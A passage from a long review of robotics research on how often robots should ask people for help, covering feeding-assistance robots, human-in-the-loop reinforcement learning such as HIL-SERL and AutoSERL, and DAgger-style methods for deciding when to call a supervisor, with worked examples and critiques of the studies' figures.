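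Because *G* is a worst case, the robot can ask pointless questions. If two ways of skewering a piece are each estimated to work 80 per cent of the time, give or take 15 points, *G* is again 0.3 and the robot asks, although either would do. Myers and colleagues' driving method avoids this by asking only when the answer is likely to lead to a better action.

### Predicting the workload

To predict *W*, Banerjee and colleagues ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who restricted their own movements to simulate a stroke, and 89 people without limitations. For about an hour and a half, participants answered a robot's questions every minute or two, often while adding numbers or transcribing a video. Depending on the question, they picked a food's name from a list, drew a box around the food, or explained why the robot had failed to pick it up.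 After each question they rated the workload, and the researchers converted their ratings to a score from 0 to 1.

The average score was 0.40 for the people with limitations and the therapists, and 0.36 for everyone else. The difference is statistically significant but small, and the questionnaire's wording alone could explain it. People with limitations rated how "mentally or physically" demanding the task was, while people without limitations rated only how mentally demanding it was.

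The model predicts workload from the question's difficulty and type and from what else the person is doing. Its typical error was about 0.24, compared with 0.30 for guessing the same value for everyone, so it is a rough guide to any one person's workload. Including more of the earlier questions didn't improve the predictions. That is surprising if questions tire people, but each condition lasted only five and a half minutes, which may be too short for fatigue to show.

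The choice of workload model made a large difference in simulation. With the model trained on people without limitations, the robot asked about 87 per cent of food items, and 67 per cent of its attempts succeeded. With the model trained on people with limitations and the therapists, it asked about 33 per cent and succeeded 34 per cent of the time, little better than the 29 per cent for a robot that never asked. The test covered only banana and carrot, but it suggests that a robot that expects disabled users to find questions tiring may feed them worse because it asks them less.

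### A plate of three foods

Nineteen people then tried a real robot arm. Eighteen were aged 19 to 31 and had no mobility limitations, and one was 46 and had multiple sclerosis. With each of three methods, they received two plates, each holding one piece of banana, one of carrot and one of cantaloupe. The robot had up to three attempts at each piece, and people answered its questions aloud.

| Method | Questions per plate | Pieces picked up, out of 3 | Mental workload (1 to 5) | Rated success (1 to 5) |
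|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | 0 | 2.00 | 1.24 | 3.03 |
| Ask selectively | 1.74 | 2.53 | 2.26 | 4.06 |
| Always ask | 3 | 2.68 | 3.03 | 4.67 |

Each of the selective robot's questions gained about 0.3 of a piece of food. Asking constantly took another 1.26 questions per plate, each of which gained only about 0.12 of a piece, so the selective method mostly left out the less useful questions. Banerjee and colleagues say that it usually asked only about the banana, but it averaged 1.74 questions per plate, so it often asked about a second food too. At that rate, a 30-bite meal would involve about 17 questions, though a robot that keeps learning should ask fewer as foods become familiar.

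The participant with multiple sclerosis reported low workload with every method, even when the robot always asked. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this was because the questions were easy and the participant was used to asking for help. One person's ratings aren't conclusive, but they are a reason to let each user set *w* instead of relying on an average for disabled people. The same participant said that wearing sensors to measure workload would add stress.

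Nobody in this trial was watching television or talking to friends, and three pieces of food aren't a meal.

### Meals outside the laboratory

In *Lessons Learned from Designing and Evaluating a Robot-assisted Feeding System*, Nanavati, Gordon and colleagues (2025) tested their robot with six people with motor impairments, who each ate a meal of their choice in a cafeteria, office or conference room. One of them then used the robot at home for five days and ate ten meals with it. This was Jonathan Ko, a co-author of the research, according to the University of Washington's *assistive feeding robot gets tested outside the lab* (2025).

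The robot involves the user in selecting bites, which helps it handle unfamiliar foods, and users can customize it for different places. Nanavati and colleagues conclude that unexpected situations are inevitable outside the laboratory, but that users can overcome many of them if they have enough control. Users may therefore want to give some of this feedback despite the effort, because choosing a bite lets them decide what they eat next. The alternative, being fed by a caregiver, can make people feel self-conscious, pressured or burdensome.

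People vary in how much control they want. In *FEAST*, Jenamani, Silver and colleagues (2025) interviewed 21 people who need help with eating and collected 46 types of request for changes to a feeding robot. One person wanted it to move as fast as possible, while another had a breathing tube and needed to eat slowly. When eating with others, one person wanted the robot to choose the bites. Another said that pressing a switch and then waiting made them feel "no longer in control".

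FEAST is a robot arm that feeds people, gives them drinks and wipes their mouths. Users say or type what they want changed, and a language model translates this into new settings, such as a lower speed. Software then checks that each change stays within fixed safety limits. By Jenamani and colleagues' own count, FEAST can handle 36 of the 46 types of request, compared with 17 for Nanavati and colleagues' system. Users can also invent gestures. One chose to signal by holding their mouth open for a long time, because talking would set off the normal open-mouth signal.

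FEAST also reduces the effort of answering by treating silence as agreement. It shows the bite it has chosen and picks it up if the user doesn't respond within 10 seconds. By default, it waits for explicit confirmation before bringing food to the mouth, where a mistake could hurt someone. Waiting out the 10 seconds before every pickup would take five minutes of a 30-bite meal. Users can shorten the wait or turn off the request for confirmation, which gives them much the same control as setting *w* themselves.

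In January 2025, two people with motor impairments used FEAST at home over five days. Each ate one meal alone, one in front of the television and one with other people. Jenamani and colleagues report that researchers rarely had to intervene and that both users found the mental workload low. Both said they had more control and independence than with a human caregiver, and one found it easier to convey preferences to the robot.

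These results are encouraging, but the two users were co-authors who had been helping to develop the system since 2022. An occupational therapist who was new to FEAST also managed to personalize it, but didn't depend on it. Together, the two home trials cover 16 meals and three users, all of whom had helped design the robot. The trials can't show whether a new user would still be willing to answer the robot's questions after a month.

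### Replacing questions with signals

A robot that can detect when someone is ready for another bite doesn't have to ask. *WAFFLE* (2025) describes a system that uses wearable sensors to detect chewing and waits until it subsides. All 15 people who tried it while eating alone found its timing appropriate, compared with eight when the robot fed them at fixed intervals. But all 15 were also happy with a robot that waited for them to open their mouths.

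The sensors helped less when people ate in company. Thirteen people approved of the sensors' timing there, the same number as for fixed intervals, and 11 approved of waiting for an open mouth. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (2026) argues that a robot at a shared table has to fit in with the conversation and the behaviour of the group, of which chewing is only a part. Two people with motor impairments also tried the sensors and approved of the timing, but users like Banerjee and colleagues' participant may not want to wear them.

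### Choosing what kind of question to ask

A robot can also save effort by choosing an easier kind of question. Anand and Saisubramanian give each feedback format a cost and a probability that the person will answer. Their seven formats include approving an action, correcting it, choosing the safer of two actions and letting the robot track the person's gaze. The robot first picks situations where its predictions of harm have been most wrong, and then chooses a format by its score:

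**score = chance of an answer × information gained ÷ cost + bonus for formats rarely used so far**

(The printed formula divides by the information gained, which would favour uninformative questions. The paper's description says the opposite, so this is probably a slip.)

Suppose a correction provides 8 units of information, costs 10 and has a 50 per cent chance of an answer, while a yes-or-no approval provides 2 units, costs 3 and has a 90 per cent chance. Leaving out the bonus, the correction scores 0.4 and the approval 0.6, so the robot asks for approval even though a correction would teach it more. A format that the user is physically unable to provide must be left off the list. If its chance of an answer were only set to zero, the bonus for an unused format would keep growing until the robot asked for it.

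In four simulated tasks, this method avoided side effects as well as or better than the alternatives for the same feedback budget. Corrections alone taught the robot quickly but required constant supervision. Anand and Saisubramanian assume that the robot knows each format's cost in advance and that people answer immediately and accurately, which is a lot to expect of someone who is eating. They plan user studies to test these assumptions.

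### Questions that pay off later

Banerjee and colleagues' rule accounts only for the piece of food in front of the robot. But an answer about one banana slice can also help with the slices still on the plate, so asking about the first of twelve can be more useful than asking about the last.

*Optimal Interactive Learning on the Job via Facility Location Planning* (Vats, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to plan a robot's questions across a series of tasks. For each task, the robot can use a skill it already has, ask the person to teach it a new one, ask how they want the task done, or ask them to do it. The problem resembles a company's decision about where to open warehouses. Learning a skill takes a lot of effort at first, just as opening a warehouse takes a lot of money, but the skill can then serve many later tasks with little extra effort.

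In one set of simulations, teaching the robot a skill cost 100, stating a preference 20, doing a task by hand 80 and having the robot do it 10. If the robot learns the skill successfully, having it move *n* identical objects would therefore cost 120 + 10*n*, including teaching and one stated preference, while having the person move them would cost 80*n*. The person's total is lower for one object (80 against 130), but the robot's is lower for two (140 against 160). If teaching costs 200, as Vats and colleagues assumed for a novice, the robot's total is lower only for four or more objects.

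Vats and colleagues also tested the planner on a real arm that sorted 20 objects from a conveyor belt. In the four runs where teaching worked, it made an average of 1.5 requests for preferences, compared with 14 for a method that asked whenever it was unsure. The planner's total cost was 870 and the other method's was 1,075, a reduction of 19 per cent (the paper reports 23). However, the planner left the person to sort about 12 objects, compared with 10 for the other method. It saved effort overall only because of the costs the researchers had assigned. They didn't measure how tiring anyone found the work, and a pretrained program supplied the demonstrations.

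A person who can't feed themselves can't take over from a feeding robot, so the robot would have to ask a caregiver, and the planner would have to count the caregiver's time as a cost. The planner also needs to know the tasks in advance, which is easier in feeding than in most jobs because the robot can see what is on the plate. Its assumption that preferences don't change is less reliable, since people may want to eat faster or slower as a meal goes on.

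### Who starts the feedback

All these methods decide when the robot should ask, but people can also give feedback unprompted. In a virtual-reality experiment by Coroiu and colleagues, 44 people sorted crates next to a robot that carried the crates. Participants gave a thumbs up or down for whether the robot kept enough distance from others. The system asked 21 of them for feedback after every third crate, while the other 23 opened the feedback screen whenever they liked.

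People gave an average of 9.2 ratings when the system asked for them and 5.2 when they chose when to give them. Mental workload and the time per rating did not clearly differ, and Coroiu and colleagues conclude that asking produced more data without additional effort. But if each rating took about the same time, giving 76 per cent more ratings took about 76 per cent more time in total. The workload estimate is also too imprecise to rule out a moderate difference.

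The prompted ratings, which matched people's sense of safety less well, were also more favourable, with 93 per cent positive compared with 78 per cent of the unprompted ones. The prompts came just after the robot completed a delivery, which may have put people in a generous mood. The wording may also have mattered, because the robots always stopped before colliding, so the distance was in a sense always sufficient.

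The 20 studies in Coroiu and colleagues' review would rarely have detected this difference, because only one examined when people gave feedback. In those that counted inputs, a higher count could look like success even when it meant more work for the person. Ten of the 20 studies had fewer than 25 participants, and the participants in the larger ones weren't representative of the people who would use the robots.

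A robot that relies on people to speak up may hear nothing from some of them. Coroiu and colleagues excluded four participants for giving no feedback at all. A feeding robot still has to serve users who stay silent, and it can't safely assume that they are satisfied.

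## Training with a person ready to take over

A technician who sets up a robot can usually take over its arm, but most people who use a feeding robot can't. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (2024; published in *Science Robotics* in 2025), Luo, Xu and colleagues describe HIL-SERL, a training method in which a robot arm practises a task by trial and error while a technician stands by to take over. The arms learned most of their tasks, such as pushing a memory card into a computer's motherboard, in one to two and a half hours.

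### How the training works

Training a policy for one task takes five steps:

1. The technician steers the arm through the task about ten times with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller for moving and turning the gripper, and presses a button when the task is complete. This takes about five minutes and produces about 200 camera images of success and 1,000 of failure.
2. A neural network learns from these images to recognize success, usually with more than 95 per cent accuracy. It serves as a very simple reward model, giving 1 for a completed task and 0 for anything else.
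3. The technician gives 20 to 30 demonstrations.
4. The robot practises in short attempts, usually of 10 to 20 seconds at most. After each one, either the robot or the technician puts everything back.
5. The technician takes over whenever the arm is stuck or about to do harm.

The computer keeps two stores. One holds the demonstrations and takeovers, and the other holds everything that happens during practice, including the takeovers. Each training update draws half of its examples from each store. As a hypothetical example, if the first store held 2,000 moments and the second held 20,000, the computer would use each human example about ten times as often as each of the robot's own.

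From these examples, the computer estimates *Q*(*x*, *u*), the long-run value of taking action *u* in situation *x*. Training pushes the estimate towards

*Q*(*x*, *u*) = *r* + γ*Q*(*x*′, *u*′)

where *r* is the success detector's reward, *x*′ is the next situation and *u*′ is the policy's next action. The computer then adjusts the policy to favour actions with higher values. Because γ is less than 1, earlier success is worth more. For the memory card, γ was 0.97 and the robot took ten actions a second, so a success 4.8 seconds away was worth about 0.23 and one 8.3 seconds away about 0.08. This gives the robot a reason to become faster than the person who taught it.

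### Why a takeover teaches more than another demonstration

A robot that moves at random almost never gets a memory card into its slot, so it has no reward to learn from. When Luo and colleagues left out both demonstrations and takeovers, the robot failed every time on all three tasks they tested.

A takeover starts from a situation caused by the robot's own mistakes, such as a card tilted against the edge of the slot. The reward at the end raises the value of the actions that led out of that situation, through the equation above. Another demonstration, by contrast, would mostly repeat what the robot has already seen.

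To test this, Luo and colleagues gave the robot 200 demonstrations and no takeovers. It succeeded 48 per cent of the time with the memory card and never fitted a car dashboard panel. With takeovers and about 20 demonstrations, it succeeded every time at both tasks. On the third task, flipping an object in a pan, it succeeded every time without takeovers. The flip is a quick movement that the robot mostly plans in advance, so a person has little chance to correct it.

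Taking over too much can make the robot worse. Luo and colleagues warn against repeatedly steering it all the way to success, because the computer then overestimates the value of what the robot did before the takeover. Suppose the cup robot nearly drops a cup, and the technician takes over and puts the cup in the dishwasher. The attempt earns a reward of 1, and the equation passes some of the credit back to the near-drop. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes this problem and points out that storing a takeover only as data ignores the person's judgement that the robot should change what it is doing. *GAINS* (2026) adds that real takeovers are often late or inconsistent. The technician therefore needs some skill in choosing when to take over and when to let the robot keep trying.

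### Results

Luo and colleagues trained policies for 12 tasks, and each policy succeeded in all 100 of its tests. For comparison, they trained policies for most of the tasks with HG-DAgger, an imitation method in which a person also takes over but the robot only copies what the person does. Both methods got the same number of attempts and roughly the same number of takeovers.

| Task | Training time with HIL-SERL | Success with imitation | Success with HIL-SERL | Seconds per task, imitation | Seconds per task, HIL-SERL |
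|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 hours | 29% | 100% | 8.3 | 4.8 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 hour | 79% | 100% | 6.7 | 3.3 |
| Picking up and plugging in a USB cable | 2.5 hours | 26% | 100% | 13.4 | 6.7 |
| Fitting a car dashboard panel | 2 hours | 41% | 100% | 20.3 | 8.8 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 hours | 2% | 100% | 9.1 | 7.2 |
| Average of all 12 tasks | 2 hours | 49.7% | 100% | 9.6 | 5.4 |

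The averages include two tasks where takeovers were impractical: the pan task and knocking a block out of a Jenga tower with a whip. The imitation policy instead learned from 200 demonstrations for the pan task and 50 for the Jenga task. The average times leave out the Jenga task.

The method has a large advantage over imitation, mainly because the robot can improve on the human examples by trial and error. But a policy that succeeded in all 100 attempts could still have a failure rate of up to about 3 per cent. The starting positions varied by only a few centimetres, or not at all, and Luo and colleagues didn't test the policies in unstructured surroundings such as a home. Each new task needs training from scratch.

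### The technician's time

The training times in the table are robot time, including resets, pauses and computation but not the demonstrations or the five minutes spent on success images. Training took nearly 24 hours across all 12 tasks, but the recorded actions add up to about 12, so the robots spent only about half of the time attempting the tasks. A person did the resets for five of the tasks.

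For the memory card, 20 demonstrations of about 10 seconds each would take 3 or 4 minutes, or perhaps 7 with resets. Including the success images and the robot's 90 minutes of practice, the technician would spend a little over an hour and a half on the task, nearly all of it watching. Luo and colleagues didn't report how long it took to place the cameras, build the fixtures or set up the robot, so the real total is higher.

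The takeovers became shorter as training progressed, and the share of each attempt under human control eventually fell to zero. That final share doesn't show how much a person steered over the whole of training. *UniIntervene* (Deng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this for five tasks and found that a person controlled the arm for 34 per cent of all steps with HIL-SERL. The resulting policies succeeded 81 per cent of the time. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) found 54 per cent human control and 84 per cent success on a slightly different set of tasks.

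Both papers come from the same laboratory and promote a rival method, which is a reason for some caution. Their figures also differ widely. Wiping a whiteboard needed human control for 31 per cent of steps in the first and 63 per cent in the second, so the amount of steering evidently depends a lot on the set-up, the operator or both.

Deng and colleagues argue that most of the human effort goes into attempts that aren't dangerous but are making no progress. They don't give a breakdown, but if they are right, the technician is mostly there to get the robot unstuck. Some technicians also have to judge whether an attempt succeeded. *SLOPE* (2026), for example, used HIL-SERL in its own experiments and had the operator check each result instead of training a success detector.

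### One team's experience with low-cost arms

*Learnings from deploying Human in the Loop Reinforcement Learning (HIL-SERL) on SO-101*, an early 2026 account by Kim, Saha and colleagues, shows how much work can come before a successful run. They tried to teach a low-cost arm to pick up a cube, using software that the company Hugging Face had adapted for such arms.

In their first attempt on the real arm, the policy learned nothing in two to three hours. Camera or robot faults kept interrupting the training, and they later found a bug in the function that was supposed to resume it. They then trained in simulation for 16 hours. The policy picked up simulated cubes easily but failed completely on the real arm, perhaps because the colours, shadows and camera positions were different. After another four hours of practice on the real arm, it made some successful picks.

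Kim and colleagues noticed that the arm spent much of its time exploring empty air, and that the code for one of the original demonstrations kept the gripper within a box of about 6 by 7 by 8 centimetres. When they started from scratch with similarly tight limits, they had a working policy in about 40 minutes and a slightly more general one in about two hours. They concluded that the limits had helped a lot and that the simulation had hardly helped at all.

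The 40 minutes therefore came after six or seven hours of training on the real arm, not counting simulation or debugging. People also had to enter each reward on a keyboard and put the cube back, which the team found tedious. For most of the training, the robot earned no reward unless somebody took over.

Kim and colleagues found takeovers less tiring to give than demonstrations, but thought that two hours of demonstrations would have produced a similarly good policy by imitation. They didn't run a controlled comparison or report success rates, so this is only their impression. It seems to contradict Luo and colleagues' results, but the tasks may explain the difference. Luo and colleagues found only a small gap between the two methods on clipping a cable into place, where imitation succeeded 95 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues' task, picking up a cube, may be similarly easy to learn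 by imitation.

### Replacing the takeovers with one demonstration

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the need for constant human attention is what stops HIL-SERL from scaling. People get tired, react inconsistently and cost money for every hour of training. Their method, AutoSERL, records one demonstration and uses it to take over automatically according to three rules:

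- **Drifting away:** The software tracks a short stretch of the demonstrated path, which moves forward as the attempt goes on. If the gripper is more than 2 centimetres from the nearest point on that stretch, and the point lies ahead, the software moves the gripper there.
- **Getting stuck:** If the arm makes almost no progress along the path for 20 steps while it is close to its target, the software backs it up to a safe point and replays the next part of the demonstration.
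- **Letting go:** Once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten automatic takeovers in an attempt, the software stops taking over for good.

The last rule matters because the demonstration may not be the best way to do the task. When Liu and colleagues removed the rule, the robot's success at opening a drawer peaked and then declined. With the rule, the robot can outperform the demonstration. In one plug-insertion test, the demonstration took 99 steps and the trained policy took 54.

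AutoSERL learned six tasks and succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each. An older version of HIL-SERL without takeovers got 20 demonstrations and the same training time but never succeeded on four of the tasks. With a person taking over, HIL-SERL also succeeded in all 50 attempts on each task. It learned to plug in a USB connector two minutes faster than AutoSERL, and the two took equally long to learn the plug and drawer tasks. AutoSERL learned to hang each of three objects on a hook in 25 to 35 minutes, compared with 48 to 70 for HIL-SERL.

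These are good results, but every attempt in this comparison started from the same arrangement, and a fixed path helps most in that case. Liu and colleagues also tested one task with the plug starting up to 3 centimetres away in each direction. AutoSERL again did better than the older method, but they didn't compare it with human takeovers in that test.

### What AutoSERL still needs from people

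With AutoSERL, nobody has to steer the robot, but somebody still has to give the demonstration, replay it to choose the safe point and the point of contact, and set the distances that trigger a takeover. Changing those distances made the robot learn plug insertion less well. People also marked by hand whether attempts had succeeded, so somebody presumably still had to watch. A success detector like HIL-SERL's could do the marking on tasks where it is accurate enough.

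Lin and colleagues tested AutoSERL on USB insertion and four tasks that Liu and colleagues hadn't tried, and found that it still needed human help:

| Method | Average success | Steps under human control |
|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 84% | 54% |
| AutoSERL | 74% | 14% |
| UniIntervene | 84% | 19% |
| UniIntervene++ (Lin and colleagues' own) | 90% | 0.8% |

The share of steps that needed help ranged from 0.1 per cent when inserting a tube to 34 per cent when folding a towel. When the task was to move a ring, the gripper sometimes closed without catching it. AutoSERL then steered the arm back to the demonstrated path and continued with an empty gripper. The ring task is a demanding test because Liu and colleagues designed AutoSERL for robots that already hold the object, and it doesn't control the gripper. They acknowledge that a single demonstration can't cover very varied failures.

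Lin and colleagues handle the empty gripper by adding a program of task-specific movements, which can open the gripper and try again. A scheduler learns when to use this program, when to steer back to the demonstrated path and when to let the robot act on its own. On the ring task, the robot's share of control rose from 36 to 91 per cent during training. But when the researchers removed the program, the success rate fell to zero on both tasks they checked.

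The 0.8 per cent doesn't include any work done to prepare the program. The technician also couldn't leave, because a person still had to be ready to override the robot in unsafe situations. The technician could do something else in the meantime only if the robot reliably called for help.

### Needs that a success detector can't see

All of these tasks end in a result that is easy to see. A camera image usually shows whether the memory card is in its slot, and the cup robot's main job is similar, since someone can check whether the cup is in the dishwasher. But it would be hard to collect 200 pictures of a robot passing the vase at a comfortable distance or staying out of the way at breakfast, and the people in the house might not agree on which pictures to include.

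The success test also affects what the robot learns from takeovers. In HIL-SERL, a takeover gives the robot new examples but doesn't change the reward. If the owner keeps taking over to steer the arm around the vase, the robot is still rewarded only for getting the cup into the dishwasher, and rewarded more for doing it quickly. Once it can manage the shorter route past the vase by itself, training will tend to favour that route again, whatever the owner showed it. In a factory, this freedom to depart from the human examples makes HIL-SERL's policies very fast.

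*ReF-HIL* reviews some methods that deal with part of this problem by penalizing whatever the robot was doing just before a takeover. The cup robot could then learn that its owner objects to the shorter route, but only if the owner were watching and willing to take over when the arm came too close.

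## Deciding when to call a busy supervisor

A technician training a robot spends most of the time waiting for something to go wrong. If the robot called whenever it needed help, the technician could do other work or look after several robots at once. But the robot would have to predict its own mistakes, and not call so often that the technician might as well have kept watching.

### Why small errors grow

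When a robot only copies demonstrations, its errors compound, and the problem gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose, using invented numbers, that such a robot makes a mistake in one step out of 1,000 and never gets back on course. It spends an average of about 5 steps off course in a 100-step task and about 19 in a 200-step task. Doubling the length nearly quadruples the number of steps off course, because a mistake is about twice as likely and leaves about twice as many steps to go wrong. If the robot could recover after one step, the averages would be 0.1 and 0.2.

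Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy called DAgger (dataset aggregation) in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The robot acts under its own policy, and a teacher gives the right action for every situation the robot reaches. The computer adds these answers to the demonstrations, retrains the policy and repeats the process. In their experiments, the teacher was a human expert for a car-racing game and a planning program for Super Mario Bros.

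A robot that takes ten actions a second would need 6,000 answers from its supervisor for ten minutes of work. People also find it hard to say what the right action is without steering the robot themselves. Later methods therefore let the person take control. With HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over, so they have to watch all the time. SafeDAgger instead uses a second neural network to predict how far the robot's next action is from what the person would do, and the robot calls the person if the gap is above a limit.

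### Why LazyDAgger counts switches

SafeDAgger also uses that prediction to decide when to take control back, so it can end a takeover after a step or two and then call the person again. LazyDAgger keeps the person in control until the gap between the robot's proposed action and the person's falls well below the threshold for calling. It can measure this gap directly because the person is steering.

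Hoque and colleagues compared the two rules on a real robot that had to smooth, align and fold a piece of fabric, with a person giving the help. Over ten attempts each, the results were:

| Rule | Switches of control | Actions by the person | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 53 | 34 | 2 |
| LazyDAgger | 21 | 43 | 8 |

SafeDAgger required fewer actions from the person than LazyDAgger (34 versus 43) but more switches (53 versus 21). If a switch takes as long as 30 actions, as in the earlier example, SafeDAgger takes 53 × 30 + 34 = 1,624 units of the person's time and LazyDAgger takes 21 × 30 + 43 = 673. LazyDAgger takes less time whenever a switch lasts longer than about 0.28 of an action, as it would in almost any real job. Its longer takeovers also got the robot past the difficult stages, whereas SafeDAgger's often ended too early.

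### ThriftyDAgger's two tests

Neither rule lets the supervisor set how often the robot may call. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) takes that rate as an input. The robot calls when a situation is either novel or risky.

To measure novelty, the computer trains five policies on different random samples of the person's examples and checks how much they disagree. The policies tend to disagree more in unfamiliar situations because they have no examples to copy. In a familiar situation, the cup robot's five policies might propose moving 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0 and 2.0 centimetres to the left. The variance, which is the average squared distance from their mean, is 0.004. In an unfamiliar situation, they might propose 3, −1, 2, 0 and 1 centimetres, with a variance of 2.

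A familiar situation can still be dangerous if it demands precision, such as bringing a spoon to someone's mouth. The risk test therefore estimates the chance that the robot will complete the task:

**risk = 1 − estimated chance of success from here under the robot's own policy**

The estimate comes from a value function similar to the one in HIL-SERL, trained on both the person's and the robot's attempts. With a discount factor γ of 0.9999, a success 175 steps away still has a value of 0.98, so the value is close to the probability of success. The function only has to separate risky situations from safe ones, which is easier than ranking every possible action.

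Hoque and colleagues give an example of each kind of call from early in training, when a simulated arm was learning to put a ring over a peg. In one attempt, the arm called because it had missed the ring and was in a novel situation. In another, the ring started in an awkward position, and the arm called because it was unlikely to succeed.

### From a target to a threshold

Suppose the supervisor sets a target of 5 per cent and the robot has taken 1,000 steps so far. The computer scores all 1,000 situations for novelty and risk, and sets each threshold so that 50 scores lie above it. In this example, the risk threshold is 0.6. The computer recalculates both thresholds after every attempt.

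If the next 1,000 steps are similar, about 50 will exceed the novelty threshold and about 50 will exceed the risk threshold. Together that makes about 50 steps if the same steps exceed both thresholds, and about 100, twice the target, if no step exceeds both. The robot usually makes fewer calls than this, because trouble tends to last for several steps. If the 100 steps came in 20 runs of five, the person would take over at the start of each run and the robot would call only 20 times.

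The robot takes back control when its proposed action differs from the person's by less than the average difference in situations where the person has steered, and its risk is below the median of all the situations it has visited. If that median is 0.2, a robot that called for help at a risk of 0.6 won't resume until the risk falls below 0.2. This prevents the rapid switching that SafeDAgger causes.

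The target limits the number of calls but not the length of takeovers. If each of the 20 calls lasted 20 steps, the person would steer for 400 of the 1,000 steps, despite a target of 5 per cent.

The thresholds are also relative. A robot with a 90 per cent risk of failure nearly everywhere would call only in its worst moments, while a nearly faultless one could keep calling about minor risks. The supervisor therefore has to adjust the target as the robot improves. Hoque and colleagues suggest a higher target in training than in use, and a lower one at night, when fewer people are available.

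### What the budget bought

The main test used the simulated ring task, with a person steering by keyboard and a target of 1 per cent. Each method started with 30 demonstrations and trained for 10,000 steps. (The steering figures below leave out the demonstrations.)

| Method | Takeovers | Steps steered by the person | Success without help afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeDAgger | 334 | 1,540 | 24% |
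| LazyDAgger | 82 | 996 | 48% |
| HG-DAgger | 124 | 1,705 | 57% |
| ThriftyDAgger | 84 | 4,153 | 73% |

ThriftyDAgger produced the best policy and called the supervisor about as rarely as LazyDAgger, but the supervisor steered for 42 per cent of the training steps, four times as many as with LazyDAgger. Some of its advantage probably comes from these extra examples. They don't explain all of it, because a version without the novelty test used 2,555 steps of steering, more than HG-DAgger, and succeeded only 49 per cent of the time. Removing the risk test also cut success to 49 per cent.

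On a harder simulated task, stacking blocks, ThriftyDAgger succeeded 52 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for HG-DAgger, in which a person watches the robot and chooses when to help. ThriftyDAgger therefore did nearly as well without needing anyone to watch.

The physical test used a surgical robot that had to thread a cable around four pegs. After 1,500 steps of training, the ThriftyDAgger policy succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts without help and the HG-DAgger policy in 10, a difference that could easily be chance. Both succeeded in all 15 when a person could help. During training, the person steered for 23 per cent of the steps with ThriftyDAgger and 20 per cent with HG-DAgger.

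### Three robots and a memory game

Hoque and colleagues also tested how calls affect someone who is doing something else. Ten people aged 18 to 37, some with no experience of robotics, each supervised three simulated arms on the ring task. In between, they played a game of finding matching pairs of cards. When a chime sounded, they left the game, helped every robot in the queue and then went back to the cards. With HG-DAgger there was no game, because they had to watch all three robots. The averages were:

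| Method | Takeovers | Seconds spent steering | Tasks completed by robots | Card pairs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | 10.6 | 533 | 5.1 | No game |
| SafeDAgger | 22.1 | 448 | 3.0 | 17.7 |
| LazyDAgger | 10.0 | 415 | 5.1 | 20.9 |
| ThriftyDAgger | 7.9 | 365 | 9.2 | 33.0 |

With ThriftyDAgger, the robots completed 80 per cent more tasks than with LazyDAgger, and people found 58 per cent more pairs in the game. Fewer calls left them more time to play, and the robots spent less time waiting in the queue.

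But people still spent 58 per cent of a session of about ten minutes steering, which left them a little over four minutes for the cards. Robots that need this much help would not be worth using for anyone with a real job to do. These robots were early in their training, so the share should fall as they learn, but the study was too short to show by how much.

After trying all four methods, people rated how mentally demanding and frustrating each was. They gave ThriftyDAgger and LazyDAgger similar ratings, and found HG-DAgger and SafeDAgger more demanding and more frustrating. Some struggled to keep track of three robots with HG-DAgger. With SafeDAgger, they complained that the robots kept calling in very similar situations. People evidently noticed the reduction from 22 calls to 10, but perhaps not the further reduction to 8.

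### Sharing supervisors across a fleet

When several robots call at once, somebody has to decide which to help first. In the memory-game study, people simply took them in order. *Fleet-DAgger* instead gives each robot a priority score at every step and sends free supervisors to the robots with the highest scores. Its preferred rule puts robots in this order:

1. Robots that have failed and can't continue, such as one that has fallen over.
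2. Robots that are uncertain what to do.
3. Robots that are likely to fail soon.

Early in training, the rule leaves failed robots idle for a while. A poor policy would soon fail again after a reset, so the supervisors' time is better used for steering, which gives the whole fleet examples to learn from. Once supervisors start helping a robot, they stay for a minimum number of steps. A robot with a score of zero gets no help, even if a supervisor is free.

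The paper's full formula for return on human effort is

**return = (supervisors ÷ robots) × total reward ÷ (1 + total human time)**

In the experiments, each completed task earns a reward of 1, and the unit of human time is 100 steps spent helping. As an invented example, suppose 100 robots with 10 supervisors complete 800 tasks with 40,000 steps of help. The return is 0.1 × 800 ÷ 401, or about 0.20. If the robots complete 900 tasks with 30,000 steps of help under a better rule, the return rises to 0.1 × 900 ÷ 301, or about 0.30.

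A high return doesn't always mean the fleet is useful. If the robots completed only 50 tasks with 1,000 steps of help, the return would be about 0.45, the highest of the three. A company therefore also has to look at the number of completed tasks. The formula also ignores the time supervisors spend waiting, which the company still pays for. Doubling the staff without changing the total reward or time spent helping would double the return.

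In simulation, 100 robots practised walking on two legs, walking on four legs or turning a cube in a robotic hand, while ten trained programs acted as supervisors. The preferred rule achieved up to 8.8 times the return of the alternatives. Increasing the number of supervisors from 25 to 50 hardly raised the number of completed walking tasks, and ten supervisors gave the highest return. These figures don't show how many robots a real operator can look after, because the programs never got tired and could move between robots instantly. If each switch took as long as 30 actions, a five-step takeover would take up 65 units of a real supervisor's time, but the formula would include only five.

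Which robots got help mattered less for learning than these results suggest. After training, the researchers tested the policies without steering. On the cube task, a fleet whose supervisors had helped robots at random completed 7,360 turns, compared with 6,033 under the preferred rule and 4,296 under a version of ThriftyDAgger. The preferred rule did beat random help on both walking tasks, though only slightly on the two-legged one.

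The advantage was also small in a test with real people, in which two of the researchers supervised four robot arms that pushed cubes to a target. One explanation is that people choose arbitrarily between equally good actions. If in half the examples the person pushes a cube from the left first and in the other half from the top, a robot will be uncertain which to do, even though either would work, and will call for help it doesn't need.

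### Calling when progress stalls

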